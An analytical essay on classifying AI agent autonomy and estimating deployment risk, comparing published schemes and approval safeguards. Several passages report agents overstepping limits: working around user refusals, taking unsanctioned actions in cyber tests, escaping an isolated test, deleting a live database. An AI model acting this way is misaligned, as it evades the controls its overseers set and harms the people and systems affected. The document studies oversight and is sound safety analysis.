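| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
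| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking whether systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions had low risk scores, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were tests, not real attacks. It estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a person involved in some way. It also estimated that 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000 in this sample, were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

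People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Possible reasons are that long tasks have more steps to approve and that experienced users may be more likely to attempt them.

The ratings deserve some scepticism. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic treats the risk scores as useful for comparing actions, not as exact measurements. Some comparisons are also questionable, since cryptocurrency trading was rated safer than fixing a website, and someone whose savings were at stake might disagree. The API data covers only single calls, so it can't show the combined risk of several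 low-risk calls. An agent might get low scores for editing a test and then starting a build, even if the two steps together lead to a change in the live system.

### Automated checks and human control

In auto mode, a person no longer judges most of the agent's actions. Whether people still control the agent depends partly on what they can decide about the automated check used instead.

Users keep quite a lot of control. They can add rules for actions the check must never approve, and they can switch to another mode. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The check acts for users much as a fuse acts for an electrician. The fuse cuts the current without asking anyone, but we would still say that the electrician who chose it controls how much current the circuit can carry.

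However, the language model that does the checking is less predictable than a fuse, because nobody can list beforehand everything it will block. Most users also didn't write the rules it applies. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan, so some people will have handed over approval without deciding to. Willison (2026) reported in August that an outside researcher had found that the check can make mistakes.

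People can make automated permission checks match their wishes more closely by stating what they allow. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that such checks were better at telling permitted actions from unauthorised ones when the user's request stated its limits. In the tests with stated limits, the checks still let through 26 unauthorised actions and blocked 14 permitted ones.

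Blocking an action may also leave the agent free to reach the same result another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code likewise looks for another route after a block. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but a user who doesn't want the agent to use a password at all has to forbid using it, not just opening one file that contains it.

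When people hand control to automated checks, they also have to supervise those checks. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Agents wrote the code, and other agents reviewed it. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform. The operator came to distrust tests that had never failed, so she recreated failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

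An automated check should count as a limit that people set beforehand, not as human approval, because no person has considered the action. It counts as such a limit only to the extent that people understand its rules and can change them. Replacing a tired reviewer with a good check can make a deployment safer, even though people then make fewer of the decisions.

In set-up 4, a check might stop the agent from deleting a backup but allow it to deploy a faulty program, since a deployment could look like part of the repair. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Another permission prompt is unlikely to be enough, because testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The healthcare operator instead saved her attention for a few decisions. Agents couldn't reach the live data, and no change went live until she had tried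 it on a private copy of the platform and approved it. This worked well for pages she could see and use, but she couldn't tell this way whether a backup would work.

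## Combining the dimensions into one classification

We can place the four versions of the date repair on a grid of predictability against scope.

| | Narrow scope (offline container) | Broad scope (live system) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps known before the run | Set-up 1: people can approve every step beforehand and undo everything afterwards | Set-up 2: people can approve every step beforehand but may be unable to undo the last one |
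| Steps chosen during the run | Set-up 3: people can't approve the steps beforehand but can throw away the result | Set-up 4: people can do neither unless someone adds safeguards |

A developer can start making set-up 4 safer on either dimension, by fixing part of the plan in advance or by removing the live key.

The grid doesn't record every kind of control. If a colleague had to approve each deployment in set-up 4, the agent would plan just as freely and work on the same live system, but people would keep much more control. A fuller classification would separately grade how much control people keep.

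### Which deployments we can rank

One deployment ranks above another if its steps are at least as unpredictable and its scope is at least as broad, with a strict difference on at least one of the two. By this rule, set-up 4 ranks above the other three and set-up 1 ranks below them. Set-ups 2 and 3 can't be ranked against each other, because set-up 2 has the broader scope and set-up 3 has the less predictable steps. They are not tied, since tied deployments have the same grades on both dimensions. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs unordered a partial order.

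A finer grid leaves many pairs of cells without an order. Five grades on each dimension give 25 cells and 300 pairs. In 100 of those pairs, one cell has the higher grade for predictability and the other has the higher grade for scope.

Ranking set-ups 2 and 3 requires deciding how much extra scope matters compared with extra unpredictability. Choosing a formula also involves this decision, though it may be less obvious. On the five-step ladder of Mitchell and colleagues, the agent in set-up 3 is at step 4, and we can give the script in set-up 2 a 0 because it uses no model. On the five grades of scope, set-up 2 gets a 5 and set-up 3 gets a 2. Adding the grades puts set-up 3 ahead by 6 to 5, but taking each set-up's higher grade puts set-up 2 ahead by 5 to 4.

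The sum also depends on how many grades each scale has. If we split "live company systems" into a grade for systems that only staff use and a higher one for systems that customers use, set-up 2 gets a 6 for scope and the totals are equal, even though neither deployment has changed. The grades show only an order, so a step on one scale needn't matter as much as a step on the other.

The order of the set-ups depends on the purpose of the ranking. A manager choosing which settings file to check before launch should start with set-up 2, but one choosing which finished repair to review most carefully should start with set-up 3.

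### Ten applications graded from their code

Cihon and colleagues have published the fullest example of grading real agent software in this way. They read the code of ten AutoGen applications and graded each one lower, middle or higher on five attributes, with a higher grade meaning more autonomy.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Any code |
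| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed way | Agents interact flexibly, up to a limit | Agents interact without a limit |
| Human involvement | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
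| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Three researchers graded the applications and settled on consensus grades, looking for particular settings in the code. For example, an application gets the higher environment grade if its code switches the container off, and the higher orchestration grade if its code sets no maximum number of rounds or replies.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human involvement |
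|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Langflow | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-Academic | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| AutoGen Studio | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher |
| Sibyl System | Higher | Higher | Middle | Higher |
| h2oGPT | Higher | Higher | Middle | Middle |
| Composio | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Dream Team | Higher | Middle | Middle | Higher |
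| AutoTx | Middle | Middle | Middle | Higher |
| GraphRAG_Ollama | Middle | Lower | Lower | Lower |

This table omits observability because the paper is inconsistent about it. According to the text, no application received the lower grade, but in the paper's table five did.

Orchestration and environment are the closest of these attributes to predictability and scope. Using only those two, we can rank 36 of the 45 possible pairs of applications. Seven pairs tie, and two have no order. Adding actions and human involvement describes each application in more detail but reduces the number of ranked pairs to 32, with two ties and 11 pairs that have no order. Letta and GPT-Academic, for instance, match on orchestration and environment but differ in human involvement, because GPT-Academic always consults its user.

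### How far the graders agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of graders who gave the same grade. Pₑ is the share we would expect if they had graded at random, using each grade as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

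The overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

The graders may have agreed almost as often on actions as on orchestration, even though the kappa for actions is only 0.30. Eight of the ten applications have the same grade for actions, and people who nearly always give the same grade will often agree by chance. If the graders used each grade about as often as it appears in the consensus results, Pₑ was 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 means that they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation gives about 80% for orchestration, where the grades are more evenly spread.

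*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow a software project's rules, had a similar result. Two people agreed on 141 of 150 verdicts, or 94%, but a version of kappa for two graders was only 0.72 because most verdicts fell into the same category.

The low kappa for actions is still a problem. The applications varied too little for the study to provide much evidence that graders can reliably tell one level of action from another. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the possible actions hard to establish from the code. Ten applications are also too few for precise estimates of agreement.

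### Composio and Dream Team

Composio is a platform where users build their own agents. Its agents interact in a fixed way, but Composio consistently overrides AutoGen's default and runs their code outside a container. Dream Team develops software and checks its quality. Its agents interact more flexibly but work inside a container.

Both applications, Dream Team and Composio, have the higher grade for actions and human involvement. They differ only in orchestration, where Dream Team is higher, and environment, where Composio is higher, so neither ranks clearly above the other. The same is true of set-ups 2 and 3.

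One of Dream Team's grades is doubtful because it implies that the agents never consult the user, yet the paper also describes one that does. The grading rules seem to call for a middle grade in such mixed cases. Changing the grade wouldn't settle the ranking, since Dream Team would still be higher on orchestration.

Composio's orchestration grade matters more. An application can get the lower grade if its agents interact for at most one round, but we can predict little from that limit when an agent can run any code, as SWE-Agent can with its Bash tool. If we graded the predictability of the agents' actual steps, both applications might well be graded equally unpredictable, and Composio would rank above Dream Team because it has the broader environment. So whether we can rank the two applications depends on what we count as predictable.

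### What code doesn't show

Reading an agent's code takes few resources and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent. Cihon and colleagues point out that it misses behavior that appears only in complex environments, how agents adjust to users, and effects on the environment that accumulate over time. They also describe two agents that their grades can't rank by autonomy. One asks for approval after each mouse click, and the other asks only after trying several search tools. The second asks less often, but which one is more autonomous may depend on what each can do before asking.

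Feng and colleagues recommend code inspection only as a preliminary check. They propose "assisted evaluations", in which testers find the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a given success rate. These would capture how agents and users work together, but the results would also depend on capability. A more capable model would need less help and could move up a level even if its developer hadn't changed when it consults the user. That fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

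Later studies have examined the code of other agents, but to answer different questions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, commands chosen by the model could change the machine they ran on. Among those, 137 had some form of approval and 103 had some form of sandboxing. These figures show that a project contains a control, but not whether the control is on by default or works, so they can't confirm or contradict the AutoGen grades.

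In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the code of 13 coding agents and found that their designs don't fall into neat types. They range from Agentless, which runs ten fixed stages, to Moatless Tools, which explores a branching tree of possible solutions and uses the results to decide where to search next. AutoCodeRover always searches the program before writing a repair, but its model takes many turns within each phase, so graders could reasonably disagree about whether its orchestration is fixed or flexible. *Harness Engineering* (2026) extends this kind of study to permissions and other safety features in eleven systems.

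Cihon and colleagues suggested using AI to grade many more applications. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) does this for a different question, how agent software recovers from failures. Two models graded 50 systems separately, using public reports, and gave the same level in 298 of 400 cases. The kappa was 0.80, but this weighted version counts a near miss as partial agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.64. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

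### Ladders and profiles

A classification can give a system one overall level or a profile with a separate grade on each dimension. *Soei* (2026) proposes a single scale for coding agents, from L0 to L4. An L0 agent only suggests code, while an L4 agent adds its changes to the main program and deploys them without supervision, within a set policy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead give each agent a profile of four grades, each from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). A Waymo self-driving car gets 2 for generality and 4 for the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest. The car has more autonomy and efficacy but Claude has more generality, so neither ranks above the other.

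Efficacy itself combines two scales. One is how much an agent can change in its environment, and the other is whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent with limited impact on a physical environment gets a 3, as does one with intermediate impact on a mediated environment, so even this profile requires a judgement about how to weigh the two scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

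Porter and colleagues use eight dimensions in their INSYTE scheme, also graded from 0 to 5:

- underspecification, or how little people have spelled out about how the system should do its job;
- adaptiveness to uncertainty and change;
- breadth, or how many kinds of task it performs;
- depth, or how complex those tasks are;
- diversity of the environment;
- dynamism of the environment;
- independence from human intervention;
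- independence from human oversight.

They plot the grades on a radar chart, which has one axis for each dimension, so that people can compare systems by their shapes.

Eight dimensions with six levels each allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles. If we pick two at random, there is only about a 2.7% chance that one is at least as high as the other on every dimension. Pairs of real systems can probably be ranked this way more often, since a system that is high on one dimension tends to be high on others. Still, anyone who wants a ranking from INSYTE will usually need a further rule.

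Porter and colleagues accept this because they think ladders mislead people. A level 3 car needs a person to take over when it can't continue, but a level 3 ship under one maritime scheme doesn't. People may also assume that a system at a low level is low-risk and overlook factors such as how quickly its environment changes.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent platforms on six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy, and where the agent runs. Several axes describe kinds rather than amounts, so a platform with a visual editor, for example, isn't higher or lower than one that runs as a single background program. Li and colleagues deliberately avoid an overall ranking.

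Li and colleagues classified eight platforms and found that each had a different profile. This is weak evidence that the axes are useful, because the scheme allows 6,400 combinations and eight platforms could easily differ by chance. Their treatment of OpenClaw is more informative. OpenClaw is designed to require approval for each action, which is L2 on their autonomy axis, but many users choose to allow actions permanently, which makes it L4 in practice. Li and colleagues record both levels, so anyone comparing platforms can see that OpenClaw's autonomy level depends on a user's settings.

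Profiles also differ in what they measure. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises its survey around five dimensions, including learning and consistency over time. Neither is a separate dimension in the other three profiles. Two organisations could publish profiles of the same agent that readers can barely compare because they measure different things.

### Set-up 4 under three schemes

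*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) grades how much autonomy an organisation allows an agent, from A1 to A5. At A3, an agent carries out several steps itself, but people must approve its actions, be able to reverse them, or have some other way to limit the harm. At A4, it pursues a goal without approval for individual steps, and its actions may be irreversible.

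Applying the published definitions to set-ups 3 and 4 gives roughly the following grades. The schemes' developers haven't graded these set-ups, and other readers could defend slightly different grades.

| Scheme | Set-up 3: offline agent | Set-up 4: agent with the live key |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | The same, except that efficacy is 3 or 4 |
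| Porter and colleagues | Underspecification 5, adaptiveness 4, breadth 3, depth 3, diversity 2, dynamism 0, independence from intervention 5, independence from oversight 3 | The same, except for diversity 5, dynamism 4 and independence from oversight 3–5 |

Zheng and colleagues' ladder separates the two set-ups because people can undo everything the agent does in the container. It works less well for set-up 2. The script fits A1 in that it does one limited task when someone starts it, but A1 also assumes that this person can correct any mistake. They can't correct what customers have already done with a faulty program.

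Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions may not separate set-ups 3 and 4. The agent in set-up 3 has nearly complete control over a closed environment that people can reset, which gives it an efficacy of 3 if we treat the container as simulated. The live system in set-up 4 doesn't clearly fit their scheme. It isn't really a mediated environment, because the agent can deploy a program without going through a person, but the agent doesn't handle physical objects either. The agent's efficacy is also 3 if we call the environment mediated and the agent's impact intermediate, but 4 if we treat the live system as equivalent to a physical environment.

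INSYTE clearly separates the two set-ups, because the internet and a live system contain many more things and change much faster than an offline container. But if the developer took the live key away from set-up 4 and left the internet connection, the INSYTE profile would hardly change, because none of its eight dimensions covers what an agent has permission to change. Removing the key could move the agent down to A3 on Zheng and colleagues' ladder if people could limit any remaining harm.

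Other schemes classify the two set-ups differently again. Feng and colleagues' user roles put both at the top level because neither agent consults the developer. ASTELD would probably give both the same profile if they ran on the same platform, even though only one holds a live key.

*Soei* would put set-up 4 at L4 based on what the agent does. However, it allows an agent to work at that level only if there is evidence, such as a signed record of where each change came from, and if the permission ends automatically when results get worse. Set-up 4 meets neither condition. Describing an agent as "L4" could therefore mean that it deploys programs unsupervised or that it has met the conditions for doing so.

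### One number or several

The main argument for a ladder is that people will use it. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, note that lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, review AI systems in a large company. They expect such reviewers to apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. A single level also makes a convenient cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, used level 2 of Feng and colleagues' ladder as one of its conditions for including a system.

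Yet Zheng and colleagues themselves use two scales. They grade an agent's capability separately, from C1 to C5, and use that grade to limit how much autonomy it may have. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from INSYTE profiles. Both groups seem to want some detail and a simple result, and differ mainly in how much detail to keep.

Some evidence suggests that a longer profile is manageable. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE in two rounds. Only 57% of the first group found the process acceptably easy, but all nine people in the second group did after Porter and colleagues clarified the instructions. "Acceptably easy" included answers that the process took some effort. The questionnaire covered ease and usefulness, but not whether two people would give the same system the same grades.

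A profile is a better record than an overall number, because people can calculate the number from the grades but can't recover the grades from the number. On the scales used earlier, a total of 5 could describe the script with the live key, which has 0 for unpredictability and 5 for scope. It could also describe a program in an offline container that lets a model choose one function call, which has 3 for unpredictability and 2 for scope. Someone needs to check where the script sends the program, while the program in the container can do little harm even if nobody checks it.

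Many decisions don't need an overall score. A company could require a person to approve every change to a live system, whatever the agent's other grades. Like a ladder of levels, this rule gives a yes-or-no answer, but nobody has to decide how much predictability makes up for a broad scope.

Adding dimensions doesn't always improve a classification. Each one takes time to grade and is useful only if different graders reach similar results. For the date repair, three grades (predictability, scope and retained control) and a list of the agent's permissions would probably be enough. That list would include the live key, which several of the longer profiles leave out.

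## Using a classification to assess risk

Two deployments can have the same grades and permissions but very different risks. An agent that repairs tests all day has far more chances to do harm than one that a developer starts twice a year. To estimate risk from a class, we also need to know how often the agent acts, how often its actions are harmful, and what happens after a harmful action.

### Four terms

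A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = N × h × u × s

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, and h is the share of them that are harmful. The variable u is the share of harmful actions that are neither stopped in time nor undone, and s is the average severity of those remaining actions, in dollars or any other suitable unit.

The grades help with three of these terms. Predictability mainly affects h, because people can remove a bad step from a plan they read in advance. Scope limits s, because an action can't damage what it can't affect. Retained control largely determines u. N comes from usage records, not from the grades.

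Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. These invented figures give 365 harmful actions a year. In Anthropic's experiment with staged commands, an automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%. If those rates held here and no action could be undone, about 40 harmful actions a year would get past the automated check (365 × 0.11) and about 315 would get past a person (365 × 0.864).

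If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the check would miss about 4 harmful actions and the person about 32, still nearly eight times as many. A team can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how often its agent does harm, but it needs that rate to decide whether either total is acceptable.

The catch rates are uncertain too. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, and someone who reviewed 1,000 actions a day would pass that point early in the day. At 5%, about 347 harmful actions a year would get through. The automated check missed 17% of real cases, somewhat more than it missed of staged ones. At that rate, it would let through 62 harmful actions a year instead of 40.

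Using both safeguards together catches fewer actions than their separate miss rates suggest. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 staged commands. The testers refused only six of those, but would have refused about 16 if they had spotted them as reliably as the rest. Multiplying the two miss rates gives about 35 uncaught actions a year, while the experiment's combined result implies about 38.

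The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's test, which here would mean four harmless actions a day. It would catch a harmful action slightly less than once a day, so about four in five blocks would be mistakes. A developer who noticed this might start to override every block.

Being able to undo actions can reduce harm more than a better check does. Suppose people can reverse nine in ten of the harmful actions that get through, as they might in a repository that keeps every earlier version. Human approval then leaves about 32 harmful actions a year, compared with 40 for the automated check when nobody can undo anything. People can reverse the damage only if someone notices it in time.

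An average severity can hide the few actions that cause most of the loss. Suppose 39 of the 40 uncaught actions cost $100 each and the other destroys a database worth $1 million. A new safeguard that stops 38 of the $100 actions removes 95% of the uncaught actions but only 0.4% of the loss. It is usually better to estimate the loss from each kind of action separately, such as editing, sending and deploying, and then add the results.

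For the worst outcomes, the chance of at least one occurring may be more useful than an average. If one in 1,000 uncaught actions would bankrupt the company, and the actions are independent, the yearly chance of bankruptcy is about 4% with the automated check and 27% with human approval. However, real failures tend to cluster, because a single wrong setting can affect every run.

### Sandboxes, fixed plans and approval steps

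Three common safeguards mainly lower different terms.

| Safeguard | Term it mainly lowers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | s: a harmful action can affect only what is inside | The agent may make just as many bad edits |
| Fixed plan | h: people or software can remove bad steps before the run | A harmful step that stays in the plan has its full effect |
| Approval step | u: someone can refuse a harmful action | The reviewer may approve it anyway |

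A sandbox can also lower u, because deleting a container undoes whatever happened inside it. A fixed plan can lower u too if it gives a reviewer one short list to read instead of fifty prompts.

One safeguard can weaken another. A developer who trusts the approval prompts may feel safe giving the agent a live key. Together, the prompts and the key lower u a little but raise s a lot.

The estimate can also rank set-ups 2 and 3 of the date repair, which the grades alone couldn't. Suppose the script in set-up 2 deploys once a day, one deployment in 1,000 is faulty, and nobody catches the fault. Customers receive a faulty program about once every three years. Suppose also that the agent in set-up 3 makes 365 harmful edits a year inside its container. The two set-ups are equally risky if one in 1,000 of those edits gets past the developer's final review and reaches customers, and set-up 3 is ten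 times as risky if one in 100 does. The ranking therefore depends on how carefully the developer reviews the finished repair, which neither predictability nor scope covers.

It also matters who can lower each term. Reid and colleagues intend their three tiers of governance as a decision tool. An organisation finds the tier its system operates at, selects controls for that tier's risks, and decides whether to deploy. A company can try to lower all four terms for an agent that accesses only the company's own database. For an agent on public infrastructure, it can still lower N and h by itself but has less control over u.

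### Estimating the harmful share

The harmful share is probably the hardest term to estimate, because it depends so much on the task and conditions. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic initially found three incidents in roughly 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, or one in 47,000. In a wider search, it found four in about 481 million records, or one in 120 million.

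These figures are compatible because they come from different conditions. The Institute gave a highly capable model a hacking task with internet access, and Anthropic explains that the safeguards it normally deploys against cyberattacks were off. The 481 million records included many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A company whose agent files invoices can't use any of these rates to estimate its own risk. It also has to keep its units consistent, because it can't simply multiply a share of runs by a number of actions.

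Anthropic first scanned the 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The count of harmful incidents therefore leaves out any that the scan missed.

If the agent in the example takes about 3,000 actions over three days and none is harmful, we can rule out a harm rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes a month of harmless actions. Claude's risk ratings of API calls can't replace such a trial, because a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't tell us how likely harm is or how severe it would be.

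### Lowering the allowed level at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues built their classification around a decision procedure. Reviewers first grade what the system can do:

- C1 systems recognise patterns or return a result when called;
- C2 systems reason well enough to advise people;
- C3 systems carry out a task that people define, such as analysing a dataset;
- C4 systems work out the tasks from a goal, such as producing a market report;
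- C5 systems can run a whole operation, such as a supply chain.

The capability grade limits how much autonomy the organisation may allow, so a C4 system can't go above A4. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at the highest level allowed. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again. At A2, the system only gives advice and people carry it out. At A1, it performs a single task each time someone calls it. If even A1 is too risky, the application needs a redesign before anyone deploys it.

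The procedure contains no formula for risk. ExxonMobil assesses risk with a questionnaire and trained advisers that it already used for other AI projects, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that other organisations use their own existing risk processes. An organisation could use the four-term estimate at this step.

Zheng and colleagues' main example is a system that maintains data from sensors on drilling equipment. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a supervising agent calls one agent to find the gaps, another to read the logs for a cause, and a third to start a repair job. Each agent is only C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues grade the system C4 because together the agents plan and complete a larger task. This is a good reason to grade whole systems instead of their parts.

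ExxonMobil allows the system only A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that depends on it, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. The system also limits how often its agents can loop, keeps a permanent record of their actions, and passes the user's identity to each tool.

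Zheng and colleagues think A3 is justified because people can check the repaired data against the original source, each agent takes only three or four steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. The last reason is less convincing given the danger of silent corruption. People can presumably reverse a repair job, but if nobody notices the errors for a month, other teams may already have used the data.

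A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. Staff have to review about 20,000 written reports on these wells a year. The system is capable of C3, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against a known right answer, and software can't correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Both systems are one level below their caps, though Zheng and colleagues don't think this is always necessary.

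These cases show that a large company can use the procedure, but they provide little evidence that it reduces harm. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how consistently people assign the levels for future work.

A lower allowed level isn't always safer. The agent in set-up 4 would probably be C4, so its cap is A4. Suppose an automated check reviews its actions and lets about 40 harmful ones through each year. If the company moves the agent down to A3 and replaces the check with a person who approves every command, the total could rise to 315. Keeping the check and adding the person would leave about 38, so most of the benefit of A3 would have to come from its other options, such as making actions reversible. The reviewers need a separate estimate for each level, based on how people will actually supervise the agent at that level.

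Moving set-up 2 down the levels would hardly reduce its risk, because the script is already close to A1 and the risk comes from the live key. The company would have to redesign the set-up, perhaps by having the script hand over the tested program instead of deploying it.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out one class altogether. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, for roughly these reasons:

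1. At each higher level of autonomy, people cede more control to the system.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risk to people.
3. A system that can write and run its own code beyond set limits may be able to override human control.
4. Partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

A higher level on their ladder means, by definition, that developers write less of the program and users give less input, so people cede control over the agent's steps. But they can keep other kinds of control. In set-up 3, the developer doesn't choose the steps but can discard everything the agent does. The claim about control therefore holds for the choice of steps, but for control in general only if the other safeguards stay the same.

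Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judge that risk grows with autonomy for nine of these values, including privacy, safety and security. For the other five, such as efficiency, they find that more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. Their catalogue is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it contains no rates of harm, so it can't show how quickly risk grows from one level of autonomy to the next.

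Some of their examples also depend more on access than on autonomy. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it, for instance, but so could a much simpler system that only transfers money, if the model chose the amount and the recipient.

Ceding control can even lower risk. In the worked example, moving approval from a person to an automated check cuts uncaught harmful actions from 315 to 40. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the person has ceded control to a safeguard, not to the agent. That seems right, but the agent has the same level on the ladder whether the check is on or off.

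They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for having people check before anyone takes an irreversible step. But it has little bearing on the top of the ladder, because the warning computers didn't plan anything or write their own code.

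The argument about overriding people is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues write that at the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code may find a way out that no developer foresaw. OpenAI's models did this in 2026 when they escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw. But the lower levels aren't safe either. Deleting PocketOS's database took one request with a token, and an agent that could only call existing functions might have made the same request.

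### Does a sandboxed coding agent count?

One objection to the ladder is that it leaves out the environment. It seems to put the agent in set-up 3 at the top because that agent writes and runs code, even though it works in an offline container. A script with a live key, however, falls below the bottom level. Mitchell and colleagues list the places where an agent can operate, which they call its "action surface", but they keep this list separate from the levels.

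Their best reply is that they oppose only systems that can go beyond the constraints people set. An offline container is such a constraint, so the agent in set-up 3 is only partly autonomous and they do not oppose it. They could add that constraints fail, and that an agent able to write any program is the most likely to find the failure. They conclude by calling for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits, and for giving people access to agents' environments so that people can refuse an action.

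This reply works, but it makes much of the argument depend on the container. Whether an agent is fully autonomous can depend on a network setting, which people can be wrong about. The agents in Irregular's tests were supposed to be offline. On this reading, someone left a connection open and unknowingly made them almost fully autonomous.

The reply also affects the claim about benefit and risk. If "fully autonomous" covers every agent that writes and runs code, the claim looks doubtful, because such agents are already useful for programming, and much of that usefulness comes from running the code they write. If it covers only agents without enforced limits, the claim is much more plausible, since a developer can get most of the benefit by running the agent in a container. But then Mitchell and colleagues are asking for less than their title suggests, because developers could keep building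 very capable coding agents as long as they enforced limits on them.

Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit of full autonomy. Yet by their own analysis, agents become more helpful at higher levels of autonomy and may find unforeseen solutions to environmental problems. Their argument depends on the last step, to full autonomy, adding little benefit and a lot of risk. That may well be true, but they don't compare this step with the earlier ones in their catalogue. They do consider the hope that highly general AI could help with climate change and hunger, but say people should keep some control over such a system too.

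Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but define full autonomy differently. They call an AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that only pursues the repair its developer asked for doesn't meet this definition, even with a live key and no sandbox. The two papers therefore oppose different systems, although both use the words "fully autonomous".

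Part of their evidence is a count of AI incidents reported in the media. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to over 600 from February 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. They take this as a sign that full autonomy would bring more incidents. But the number of incidents depends on how much people use AI as well as how often it does harm, and use grew enormously in that period. Reporters probably also paid more attention. The rise in total harm is a good reason to worry, but the count can't show that any one use became more dangerous or that autonomy was the cause.

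They also answer the complaint that human oversight slows progress. They argue that removing people deprives them of a meaningful contribution and a sense of being valued. This argument is as much about human purpose as about safety, and a risk estimate does not account for it.

### Low risk because of limited capability

A deployment can also be low-risk because its model can't do much harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says there is a low risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic previously rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

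The report makes separate claims that correspond loosely to the terms of the estimate. Its claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned bear on h, and its claims about how likely Anthropic is to prevent the resulting harm bear on u. It also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

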